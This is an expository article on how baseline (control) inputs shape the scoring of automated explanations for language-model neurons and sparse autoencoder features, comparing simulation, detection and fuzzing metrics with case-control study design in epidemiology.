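# How the choice of baseline inputs shapes conclusions about what a neuron encodes

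## How explanations of neurons are written and scored

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One common approach is to divide the network into small pieces and give each one a short label describing the inputs that make it respond, such as "legal terms" or "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". Large models have far too many pieces for people to label by hand, so since 2023 researchers have had language models write the labels and other language models test them. Nearly every test compares inputs that activate the piece with baseline inputs that mostly do not, and a label scores well if it can be used to tell the two apart. How hard that is depends a good deal on which baseline inputs the researcher picked.

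(In attribution methods, which divide the credit for one output among the parts of one input, "baseline" means a neutral reference input such as an all-black image, which is a different thing.)

### Units and their activations

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A neuron is one position in that list, and its activation is the number at that position. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the broader term "unit" for any part of a network that gives a single number for an input. The two most important kinds of unit in language models are single neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

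Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because neurons proved hard to label. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several unrelated kinds of text. A popular hypothesis, superposition, is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to recover those directions. Their SAE takes the vector x of activations at one layer and computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and c usually has more entries than x. It then reconstructs x as x̂ = Mᵀc. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous entries in c, so the SAE learns to approximate each x as a sum of a few features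 from a large dictionary.

The activation of feature i is the i-th entry of c, which gives one number per token, as for a neuron. Methods for labelling neurons need only text and one number per token, so they could be applied to SAE features with little change. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their labels, still offers OpenAI's original neuron method for them, according to its *oai_token-act-pair* page.

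### Writing an explanation

That original method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Researchers run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and record every activation. For each neuron, they give GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest single-token activations, written as a list of tokens with a number beside each. GPT-4 answers with a short phrase, which serves as the explanation.

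Later pipelines changed how the examples are presented more than they changed the underlying idea. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) gives the explainer model 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, as ordinary text with brackets around the active tokens. The prompt includes a worked example with three passages, where the bracketed words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The explanation given in the example is that the feature fires on common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment.

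The "idioms" part of that answer is reasonable, but the "positive sentiment" part rests on three cheerful sentences. The prompt includes no gloomy idiom to show whether the feature fires on those too. All the passages activate the feature, and only the unbracketed words inside them give any hint of what does not activate it. The prompt therefore provides no way to distinguish a property that the feature tracks from one that its activating passages happen to share.

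In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call an explanation at this stage a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. Scoring tests that hypothesis on fresh inputs because, as Oikarinen and colleagues point out, an explanation can overfit the examples that produced it. Inputs that a researcher picks for scoring because they activate the unit are called case inputs, and the baseline inputs they are compared with are called control inputs.

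### Simulation

Simulation is the oldest of the three main scoring methods. A language model, the simulator, reads the explanation and a passage and predicts the unit's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted activations p and true activations a over all tokens in all passages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

where a bar marks an average. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the truth, and 0 means no linear relation.

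Paulo and colleagues discuss a feature whose explanation mentions logical operators and conjunctions. In a passage about "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs", the feature fires only on "plus". Consider just the six tokens "unit", "itself", the comma, "plus", "installation" and "and", and suppose the true activation on "plus" is 8. A simulator that predicts 5 on "plus" and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of r = 1, since correlation ignores scale. If it also predicts 5 on "and", because "and" is a conjunction, r drops to 0.63. The same false alarm would lower r less if the sample also included hundreds of tokens where the feature is inactive and the simulator correctly predicts 0.

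Cunningham and colleagues give the simulator five passages with very high activations and five random passages, 640 tokens in all. The controls are therefore the tokens in the high-activation passages on which the feature is inactive, plus all the tokens in the random passages. They kept a random passage only if the activation varied within it, which excludes passages where the feature never activates. The high-activation passages are included because, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability*, neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activations to predict.

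### Detection

Simulation is slow and expensive, which matters because a single layer's SAE can have 131,000 features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection and fuzzing are at least five times cheaper, and both are now standard for SAEs.

In detection, the scorer (again a language model) reads the explanation and five shuffled passages, then marks each passage 1 if it contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. It doesn't have to find the token. The prompt used by Paulo and colleagues includes examples for the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A snippet about the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski gets a 1, and one about names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* gets a 0.

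The control inputs are whole passages, drawn at random from the corpus, on which the feature does not fire. In the first public write-up, from 2024, the research group EleutherAI used 20 of these per feature, along with 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the range of activation strength. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each. *DECODE*, a November 2026 paper on failures in automated interpretation, still relies on randomly sampled non-activating examples. The sample prompt also contains a harder item, a snippet about a *defensive* end, for which the right answer is 0. Random sampling will produce a non-activating example this close to the activating ones only by chance.

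### Fuzzing

Fuzzing returns to scoring individual tokens. The scorer reads the explanation and a passage with some tokens in brackets, then judges whether the bracketed tokens fit the explanation. With the same football explanation, the scorer should give a 1 if the brackets are around "tight end" and a 0 if they are around "about" and "men" in a sentence about offensive line coaches.

Versions of this test differ in their control inputs. EleutherAI's 2024 version built them from activating passages. Of every seven passages drawn from a given band of activation strength, five had brackets on the tokens where the neuron activated and two had brackets on randomly chosen tokens where it did not. According to Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, the controls in its version are non-activating passages with random tokens highlighted, in the same proportion as in the activating ones. The page lists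 100 passages of each kind, but the stored runs for GPT-2 small that Chen (2026) examined in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* have 20 activating passages and only five controls.

Both designs are called a "fuzzing score", but they can score the same explanation differently. Suppose that a feature fires on position names and its explanation is "text about American football", which is too vague. The explanation should score poorly when the controls are mismarked football passages, because a marked word such as "about" in a football sentence arguably does belong to text about football. It scores well when the controls are random passages on cooking or tax law. In EleutherAI's version, which uses mismarked passages, scorers mostly failed to reject the mismarked items, and the team suspected that the task was too difficult.

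Paulo and colleagues also report features for which different methods gave the same explanation very different scores. An explanation about URLs with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell highlighted links from highlighted non-links, whereas the simulator had to identify which parts of a URL activated the feature, so the rest of the URL served as controls. Another explanation, roughly "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Many passages contain such a verb without activating the feature. The two numbers in each pair are on different scales (one is a correlation), but scale alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

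### The two-by-two table

Detection and fuzzing both treat the explanation as a yes-or-no classifier of inputs, so every item falls into one of four cells.

| | Explanation fits | Explanation does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | A (hit) | B (miss) |
| Unit inactive | C (false alarm) | D (correct rejection) |

Four measures follow from the counts:

- Recall = A / (A + B). Among inputs that activate the unit, the share that the explanation fits.
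- Precision = A / (A + C). Among inputs that the explanation fits, the share that activate the unit.
- Specificity = D / (C + D). Among inputs that do not activate the unit, the share that the explanation correctly rejects.
- Balanced accuracy = the average of recall and specificity.

Neuronpedia reports balanced accuracy for fuzzing, which is useful because 0.5 always means chance. With EleutherAI's 50 activating items and 20 controls, a scorer that answered "yes" to everything would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the average of its recall of 1 and specificity of 0.

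Recall uses only the top row, so control inputs do not affect it, while specificity uses only the bottom row and so depends entirely on them. Precision uses both rows, so it also changes with the ratio of cases to controls, which the researcher sets, as in epidemiological case-control studies.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the differences with six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron fires on only the first three. The scores for four candidate explanations follow; the last two columns are calculated from the same six pictures.

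| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If a neuron activates for pictures of pets, the explanation "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Recall alone therefore can't separate "animal" from "pet". The explanation "dog" has perfect precision because every dog activates the neuron, so precision alone can't separate "dog" from "pet", and the same is true of "cat". According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common evaluation in the field is to show people a neuron's top-activating inputs and ask whether the explanation fits them, which measures only recall.

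Balanced accuracy picks out "pet" only because the inputs include a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, which are animals but not pets. If they were replaced with a chair, a car and a teapot, "animal" would score 1 in every column and tie with "pet", the correct explanation.

### Where baseline inputs enter

Control inputs affect scoring, as well as two choices a researcher has usually made before then: which unit to study and what to show the explainer.

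To find the unit for a concept, people typically run the model on prompts with the concept and prompts without it, then keep the units whose activations differ most. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) automates a search of this kind. An AI agent generates sets of prompts and retrieves candidate features partly by how well they statistically separate those sets. Which features do so depends on the prompts being compared. If French contracts were compared with English recipes, units for French, for law and for formal writing would all look like good candidates.

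The other common way to choose units is to score many and study the highest-scoring ones, but this turns out to be unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE features from two language models repeatedly, each time with a new random draw of activating examples from the same corpus. Under both simulation and detection scoring, the top ten or twenty features on one draw overlapped with the top features on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores barely changed between draws, so the averages alone would not have shown this instability.

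Most pipelines use no separate control inputs when writing an explanation, as with the idioms above, though they could. OpenAI found that scores went up when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its own explanation and then revised it using the neuron's activations on them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent also tests rival explanations against targeted control prompts before choosing one.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature description largely by its controls. They call the evidence weak if the description rests only on selected activating examples, and moderate if it predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, counterexamples, and a description that distinguishes the feature from similar ones. On this scale, a good detection score against random passages is moderate evidence.

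## The population a score describes

A typical detection test contains about equal numbers of passages that activate the unit and passages that don't, even when the unit fires on only one in a thousand passages of ordinary text. Epidemiologists oversample cases in the same way because most diseases are rare, and they have a well-developed theory of what such a sample can and can't establish.

### Case-control and cohort designs

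In a case-control study, researchers pick some people who have a disease and some who don't, then compare the two groups' past exposure to a suspected cause. Breslow's *Case-Control Studies* traces the design back at least to 1843, when Guy compared the occupations of men with consumption to those of men with other diseases. Its most famous use came in 1950, when Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared the smoking habits of people with and without lung cancer.

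Detection scoring has the same structure, with activation in place of the disease and the explanation's concept in place of the exposure. The researcher picks inputs by whether the unit fires, and a scorer then judges whether each one contains the concept.

In a cohort study, by contrast, researchers start with smokers and non-smokers and count how many in each group fall ill. The equivalent for a neuron is to collect inputs with and without the concept, then measure the neuron's activations on each group. Oikarinen and colleagues describe several scoring methods of this type. A generative model produces new inputs from the explanation, and researchers compare the neuron's activation on them with its activation on an ordinary dataset.

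The case-control design measures how often the explanation fits when the unit fires (recall), and the cohort design measures how often the unit fires when the explanation fits (precision). As with the "pets" neuron, recall alone doesn't show when an explanation is too broad, and precision alone doesn't show when it is too narrow.

Generated inputs also cause a labelling problem, because researchers usually treat the ordinary dataset as free of the concept even though some of its inputs contain it. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining the two designs, as Huang and colleagues did in 2023 by measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text.

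### Three principles for choosing controls

*Selection of Controls in Case-Control Studies* (Wacholder, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1992) sets out three principles, each guarding against a different kind of bias.

Under the study base principle, cases and controls should come from the same population, called the study base. A practical check is whether a control would have entered the study as a case if they had fallen ill. For a neuron, the study base is the corpus the researcher searched for activating inputs (which corpus that should be is a separate problem). A control passage from elsewhere fails the check because the researcher would never have found it, even if it had activated the neuron.

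Exclusions are acceptable if they apply equally to cases and controls, because they then only narrow the population. Cunningham and colleagues dropped any randomly sampled passage on which the feature's activation never varied. Their high-activation passages would all have passed the same rule, so the exclusion creates no bias within the narrower population. But that population includes only passages where the feature fires somewhere, which for a rare feature leaves out nearly the whole corpus.

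Deconfounding means separating the effect of an exposure from the effects of other things that accompany it. If heavy smokers also drink more, a study of smoking could pick up the effect of alcohol. Matching controls to cases is one remedy. Whether confounding matters for a neuron depends on the claim. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, point out that a study of a diagnostic test is purely descriptive. It measures how well the test result tracks the disease, whatever the reason for the link. An explanation used only to predict when a unit fires is like a diagnostic test. If people take the explanation to name the property that the unit responds to, such as "idioms" rather than "cheerful sentences", the claim is closer to a causal one and confounding can make it false.

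The third principle, comparable accuracy, is that errors in measuring exposure should be equally common among cases and controls. Patients who know their diagnosis may search their memories harder than healthy people. Detection mostly avoids this problem because the scorer reads shuffled passages without knowing which ones activate the unit.

Errors that are equal in both groups still distort the result, sometimes more than unequal errors do. Wacholder and colleagues give an example in which the true odds ratio (defined below) is 6. If the exposure measurement has 80% sensitivity and specificity for the cases and is perfect for the controls, the estimate is 3.2. If the measurement is equally bad for both groups, the estimate is 2.7. They still defend the principle because equal errors usually shrink an association and rarely reverse it, whereas unequal errors can create an association where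 none exists. By the same logic, a scorer that is equally noisy for both groups will usually make a good explanation look worse than it is.

### Which measures survive

Suppose a researcher keeps a fraction f of the inputs that activate the unit and a fraction g of those that don't. In the two-by-two table, the counts of hits (A), misses (B), false alarms (C) and correct rejections (D) become fA, fB, gC and gD.

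Recall is then fA / (fA + fB), and f cancels. In specificity, g cancels, so balanced accuracy doesn't change either. The same goes for AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn active input gets a higher predicted value than a randomly drawn inactive one (ties count half). Each comparison uses one input from each group, so group sizes don't matter.

Another survivor is the odds ratio, AD / BC. Early critics of case-control studies objected that comparing exposures reveals nothing about rates of disease. As Breslow recounts, Cornfield answered them in 1951 by showing that the odds ratio is the same in both directions:

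(A/B) / (C/D) = (A/C) / (B/D) = AD / BC

The left side compares the odds of exposure among the sick and the healthy, and the middle compares the odds of sickness among the exposed and the unexposed. Case-control and cohort studies of the same population should therefore agree on the odds ratio.

Precision changes to fA / (fA + gC), where f and g do not cancel. F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), IoU (intersection over union, or A / (A + B + C)), and correlation also change.

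True precision is easy to calculate if the activation frequency is known. Write r for recall, s for specificity and p for activation frequency. Out of all inputs, a share rp activate the unit and fit the explanation, and a share (1 − s)(1 − p) fit the explanation without activating the unit. Therefore

precision = rp / (rp + (1 − s)(1 − p))

Suppose an explanation has a recall of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. In a test set with 1,000 active and 1,000 inactive inputs, it fits 900 of the active inputs and 50 of the inactive ones, so its precision is 95%. In a sample of a million inputs from a corpus where the unit fires on 1 input in 1,000, it fits 900 of the 1,000 active inputs and 49,950 of the 999,000 inactive ones, so its precision is 900 / 50,850, or 1.8%.

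The next table keeps recall and specificity the same and varies how often the unit is active. The correlation is between whether the explanation fits and whether the unit is active, both yes-or-no variables.

| Activation frequency | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.925 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.925 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
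| 1 in 100 | 0.925 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.925 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.12 |

At 1 in 1,000, an explanation with a recall of 0.9 would need a specificity of 99.99% to reach a precision of 90%.

The right value of p depends on whether the scorer judges passages or tokens. A feature that fires on 1 token in 10,000, and never twice in the same passage, fires on about 1 in 300 passages of 32 tokens. For detection, p should be the frequency among passages, and for fuzzing, the frequency among tokens. The definitions of "precision" and "recall" can also differ between papers. Oikarinen and colleagues note that some papers treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, which swaps the meanings of the two terms.

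### Tests with missing and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on units with a known concept by altering the correct labels that record which inputs contain it. In the missing-labels test, each positive label has a 50% chance of becoming negative, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, randomly chosen inputs get false positive labels until the number of positives roughly doubles, which imitates an explanation that is too broad.

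A good measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. The team rescaled scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted only drops larger than 0.001. A measure passed if the score dropped for more than 90% of units in every version of the test. One version used real units from vision and language models in eight settings. The other simulated ideal units, which fire exactly when the concept is present, at activation frequencies from about 1 in 2 to 1 in 10,000.

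Here are the results on real units for the measures discussed so far, as the share of units whose score dropped.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, half top-activating inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

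F1, IoU and correlation on a uniform sample pass, and all three change with activation frequency. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC don't depend on how many inactive inputs the population contains. They therefore stay the same under case-control sampling, but they fail because, for a rare unit, that number determines whether a small false alarm rate matters.

Balanced accuracy barely falls when an explanation labels too many inputs positive for a rarely active unit. If a unit is active on a share p of inputs and the labels match its activations exactly, doubling the positive labels adds false alarms equal to a share p of all inputs. These fall among the inactive inputs, which make up a share 1 − p, so specificity drops from 1 to 1 − p/(1 − p) and balanced accuracy drops by p/(2(1 − p)). For a unit active on 1 in 1,000 inputs, balanced accuracy drops from 1 to 0.9995, while precision drops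 from 1 to 0.5. AUC has the same weakness because it equals balanced accuracy for a yes-or-no explanation.

Random extra labels are a somewhat artificial error, so the team also tried real ones, replacing each of 1,000 ImageNet classes with its smallest superclass in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Balanced accuracy dropped noticeably for 65% of the classes, compared with none when the extra labels were random, probably because many superclasses more than double the size of the concept. Balanced accuracy therefore failed less badly than it had with random labels, but it still fell well short of passing the test.

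The last row of the table covers top-and-random sampling, which OpenAI used for simulation scores. In this test, 25 inputs came from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 were random. Oikarinen and colleagues blame the oversampling of top inputs, which makes correlation behave more like recall. Oversampling contributes, but the small number of random inputs seems to matter just as much. If a share p of all inputs carries the extra labels, the chance that at least one of 25 random inputs has one is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵, which the simulations match closely.

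| Activation frequency | Chance of at least one extra label among 25 random inputs | Simulated trials in which correlation dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.7% |

If the sample contains no extra label, the correct and damaged explanations have identical labels on it, so every formula gives them the same score.

### Recording the sampling probabilities

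Doll and Hill faced the precision problem too. In Breslow's reconstruction of their London data for men aged 45 to 64, 129 cases and 119 controls smoked 25 to 49 cigarettes a day, while 2 cases and 38 controls were non-smokers. That gives an odds ratio of about 21, which doesn't measure how likely a heavy smoker was to die of lung cancer. To estimate that, Doll and Hill used government records, which showed 937,000 men of that age in Greater London and 1,474 lung cancer deaths among them each year. They scaled the controls up to that population and the cases up to that number of deaths, and got about 3 deaths a year per 1,000 heavy smokers, compared with 0.14 per 1,000 non-smokers.

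A strong association can have a low absolute rate. The explanation with a precision of 1.8% has an odds ratio of 171, about eight times the odds ratio for heavy smoking.

The general correction comes from survey sampling. The researcher records each input's probability of entering the sample and weights the input by one over that probability. In the example with a million inputs, all 1,000 active inputs entered the test set, so each has a weight of 1. Of the 999,000 inactive inputs, 1,000 entered, so each has a weight of 999. The 50 false alarms then count as 49,950, which gives the correct precision of 1.8%.

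Biesheuvel and colleagues tried this on data from 1,295 patients with suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. A blood test was abnormal in 271 of the 289 patients who had a clot and in 621 of the 1,006 who didn't, so its precision was 271 / 892, or 0.30. The team then drew repeated samples, each with all 289 patients who had a clot and 289 random patients who didn't. About 178 of these controls had an abnormal test, which would make the unweighted precision 271 / 449, or 0.60. Weighting each control by 1,006 / 289 = 3.48 brought it back to 0.30.

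This worked because the researchers had sampled from a population of known size, a design called a nested case-control study. Medical researchers often don't know the population's size, but interpretability researchers nearly always do, because they find the activating inputs by running the model over a corpus and recording every activation. They already have the activation frequency, so they could report it alongside recall and specificity without extra work.

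Weights can matter even for measures that sampling shouldn't affect. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* tested a breast cancer risk model on nested case-control samples. The C-index, a measure similar to AUC for data on when people fall ill, was 0.61 without weights and about 0.65 with them, the same as in the full population. In such samples, people observed for longer are more likely to be chosen as controls, so the controls aren't a simple random sample of healthy people. For a neuron, AUC carries over from the sample to the full population only if the sampled inactive inputs are a random draw from all inactive inputs.

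Weights work only if every input in the population had some chance of selection. If a test uses only the strongest activations as cases and only zero activations as controls, no weights can account for the inputs in between.

Noise also limits the weighted estimate. Paulo and colleagues used 100 random controls per feature. In the example with a million inputs, each of 100 controls would stand for 9,990 inactive inputs. The estimated precision would be 100% with no false alarms among the controls and 900 / (900 + 9,990), or 8%, with one, so no value in between is possible. Even an estimate of 100% is weak evidence of high precision. An explanation that wrongly fits 3% of inactive inputs would have a true precision of about 3%, yet it has about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 100 controls. The weighted estimate is right on average over many samples, but from a single sample of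 this size it is close to useless.

### The cost of rare units

A much larger uniform sample would include more inputs that activate a rarely firing unit, but labeling it is expensive. For a unit that fires on 1 input in 1,000, a researcher needs 25,000 random inputs to expect 25 active ones. Recording the activations costs little, but someone also has to judge whether each input contains the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of having crowd workers label 50,000 images at about $600 for one neuron and one explanation. For a few thousand neurons, the total can approach $1 million.

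They propose importance sampling, which means drawing informative inputs more often and then correcting for it with weights. The ideal scheme draws each input in proportion to its contribution to the correlation, which is the activation's distance from its average multiplied by the concept label's distance from its average. When a unit rarely activates and the concept is rare, nearly all inputs are close to average on both and contribute almost nothing. Inactive inputs that contain the concept, the false alarms, contribute far more. If the concept occurs in 1 input in 500, the ideal scheme draws each false alarm 499 times as often as an inactive input without the concept. Top-and-random sampling has no such preference, so it rarely finds false alarms.

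The true labels are unknown before the study, so the team estimates them with SigLIP, a low-compute model that scores how well a text fits an image. These estimates determine 80% of the sampling probability, and the other 20% is uniform. Each sampled input gets a weight equal to its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability. The uniform part gives every image some chance of selection and keeps every weight at or below 5.

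This cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. Better handling of the raters' mistakes saved another factor of about three. Crowd workers were wrong about 23% of the time, which, like false alarms, is a serious problem when a concept is rare. Suppose 5% of images contain the concept and two out of three raters say it is in a particular image. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that they're right is only 15%. A majority vote would still record the concept as present, so the team used the calculated probability as the label. Together, the two changes reduced the cost of a study of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs from about $90,000 to $2,160, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image.

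Despite the savings, the estimates are still rough. At this budget, the expected error in a correlation is about 20% of its value. The gain also depends heavily on how well SigLIP detects a neuron's concept. For neurons whose concepts it detected almost perfectly, importance sampling reduced the average error from 68% to 9%. For those whose concepts it detected barely better than chance, the error was 27% with either method. About half of the roughly 2,000 neurons compared were in the first group and a tenth in the second, but their concepts were everyday object categories, which SigLIP tends to detect well.

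SigLIP also affected the final scores, because the team used its guesses as the starting probabilities when combining the ratings. In one of the two vision models, the winning explanation method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.25 when the team used SigLIP's guesses and 0.10 when every image had the same starting probability. Its lead over the runner-up was statistically significant only when SigLIP's guesses were used. Linear Explanations had also used SigLIP to produce its explanations, so some of its lead may come from agreement between SigLIP's guesses and explanations that SigLIP helped produce. The ranking of methods was fairly stable, and I would trust it more than the absolute scores.

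The best method averaged only about 0.2 across the two models. Two recent methods that use language models to write explanations did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to the newer methods' focus on the strongest activations, which makes their explanations too specific. A test on top-activating inputs alone would not reliably distinguish these explanations from good ones.

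The same approach could work for language models, where the activations are already recorded, but researchers lack an efficient way to find the inputs that fit the explanation. In the example with a million inputs, the explanation fits 50,850 of them. If a filter could list those, a random 500 would include about nine that activate the unit, enough to show that precision is around 2% rather than 95%. A smaller uniform sample would catch some of the inputs the filter missed. Wacholder and colleagues accept two-stage designs of this kind if researchers know the relative sampling fractions and use them in the analysis.

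How well this works depends on the explanation. A keyword search can find nearly every URL with query parameters in a corpus, but no simple search will find "verbs that link a subject to additional information". A language model would have to read a large share of the corpus to list those verbs, so the objection about cost still holds for explanations like that.

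## Random and unrelated controls

Finding inputs that fit an explanation without activating the unit takes work, and most studies instead use controls that are very easy to obtain. These controls rarely include near misses, which are inputs that leave the unit inactive even though they resemble activating inputs or fit the explanation.

### Four kinds of easy control

**Random controls** are inputs drawn at random from the corpus, usually after the researcher discards any that activate the unit. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies crosscoders, relatives of the SAE that read several layers or models at once. It gives GPT-4o an explanation along with 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones, each with five tokens of context on either side. Random controls can expose an explanation so broad that it fits much ordinary text, such as "common English words".

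**Unrelated controls** are inputs written, typically by a language model, so that they don't fit the explanation. If the explanation is "legal terms", one might be a sentence about growing tomatoes. In the two-by-two table, such an input can only be a miss or a correct rejection, because a false alarm has to fit the explanation. Unrelated controls can therefore show that an explanation is too narrow, if the unit fires on them, but not that it is too broad.

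**Scrambled controls** are strings of random tokens or, for images, noise. A unit that fires on them may be responding to position in the text, or to nearly everything. If it stays inactive, the researcher learns little, since almost any explanation of the unit predicts inactivity on such inputs.

**Least-activating controls** are drawn from the inputs with the unit's lowest activations. For an SAE feature with a ReLU, the minimum is zero and nearly every passage has that value, so these controls are no different from random inactive ones. Many units in vision networks do have distinct lowest-activating images, which can be very unlike the highest-activating ones. Such controls test whether an explanation separates the two extremes, but not how well it handles inputs in between.

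Controls this easy may not affect a comparison. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the average activation on high-activating and low-activating texts for five sources of explanations, and treats a larger gap as a sign of clearer boundaries. In one layer of the model Gemma-2-9B, the high averages ranged from 17.8 to 28.7 and the low ones only from 0.5 to 0.7. Across the six layers tested, subtracting the low average changed the ranking of the sources once, swapping two that were almost tied.

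### The word "stop"

EleutherAI illustrated the problem in 2024 with a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explanation is simply "the word 'stop'". Every activating passage contains the word, so recall is 1. The near misses are passages with "stop" in any other setting, such as "bus stop". If they make up 1 passage in 2,000, the chance that 20 random controls include at least one is

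1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰ ≈ 1%

In the other 99% of tests, assuming the scorer makes no mistakes, the wrong explanation gets a balanced accuracy of 1, which the correct explanation can't beat. Even when a near miss turns up, one false alarm in 20 lowers specificity to 0.95 and balanced accuracy to 0.975, which still looks excellent. With 100 controls, the chance of including a near miss rises to 5%. A 95% chance would take about 6,000 controls.

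The random controls estimate specificity correctly here, since the specificity of "the word 'stop'" across the whole corpus is about 0.9995. But if the unit fires on 1 passage in 10,000, there are five near misses for every activating passage, so the explanation's precision is only 17%.

The opposite mistake, an explanation that is too narrow, lowers the score far more. If the explanation is "'stop' after 'don't'" but half of the activating passages have "won't" instead, recall falls to 0.5 and balanced accuracy to 0.75. This narrow explanation loses 25 points, while one that is too broad usually loses none, so anyone who selects explanations by this score will tend to end up with broad ones.

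EleutherAI acknowledged that "counterexamples sampled at random are a weak signal for precision" and expected the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific. Paulo and colleagues later wrote that including non-activating passages lets detection measure both precision and recall. That claim is too strong when the passages are chosen at random, unless near misses are common enough to appear among them.

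EleutherAI also had a language model write ten sentences to fit each of 300 explanations. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the sentences failed to activate the feature. The team suggested that the writing model may have been poor, or that the explanations may have left out necessary context, as the explanation "the word 'stop'" does.

Scrambled text can catch this error if it includes a token that the feature fires on. To find features that ignore context, EleutherAI took GPT-2 features that fire on at most 20 distinct tokens and placed each token among 19 others drawn at random from the vocabulary. They did this twice per token, for up to 40 scrambled sentences per feature, and counted how many still activated the feature. A substantial portion of the features in early layers passed this test. The "stop" feature would fail it, because "don't" or "won't" would almost never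 appear in the right place by chance.

If a feature fires on a token surrounded by nonsense, it doesn't need the context. If it stays inactive, the result is harder to interpret, because the feature may need a specific word like "don't" or may only need grammatical text.

EleutherAI's current software, delphi, offers harder controls. According to its documentation, delphi can search for non-activating passages that are close in meaning to the activating ones, and it can also show some of them to the explainer model. Users turn this on in the settings.

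### Severe cases and healthy volunteers

Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test looks more accurate when researchers try it on severely ill patients and healthy volunteers than when they try it on the people who would take it in practice. Many of these people have mild disease or a different condition with the same symptoms.

Two reviews estimated the size of the effect using the diagnostic odds ratio, AD / BC in the two-by-two table. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer et al., 1999) examined 184 studies. Those that compared patients with a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those that used a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Rutjes et al., 2006) covered 487 studies. The corresponding ratio was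 4.9 for designs with severe cases and healthy controls, but the confidence interval was 0.6 to 37.3, so that figure alone is weak evidence of any inflation.

A test with a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity of 0.80 has an odds ratio of 16. Multiplying that ratio by 3.0 is like raising both sensitivity and specificity to 0.87, and multiplying it by 4.9 is like raising both to 0.90.

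Cornfield showed that the odds ratio is the same in case-control and cohort studies, assuming the cases and controls represent the sick and healthy members of one population. Healthy volunteers don't represent the people who come to a clinic with symptoms and turn out not to have the disease, so his result doesn't apply when they are the controls.

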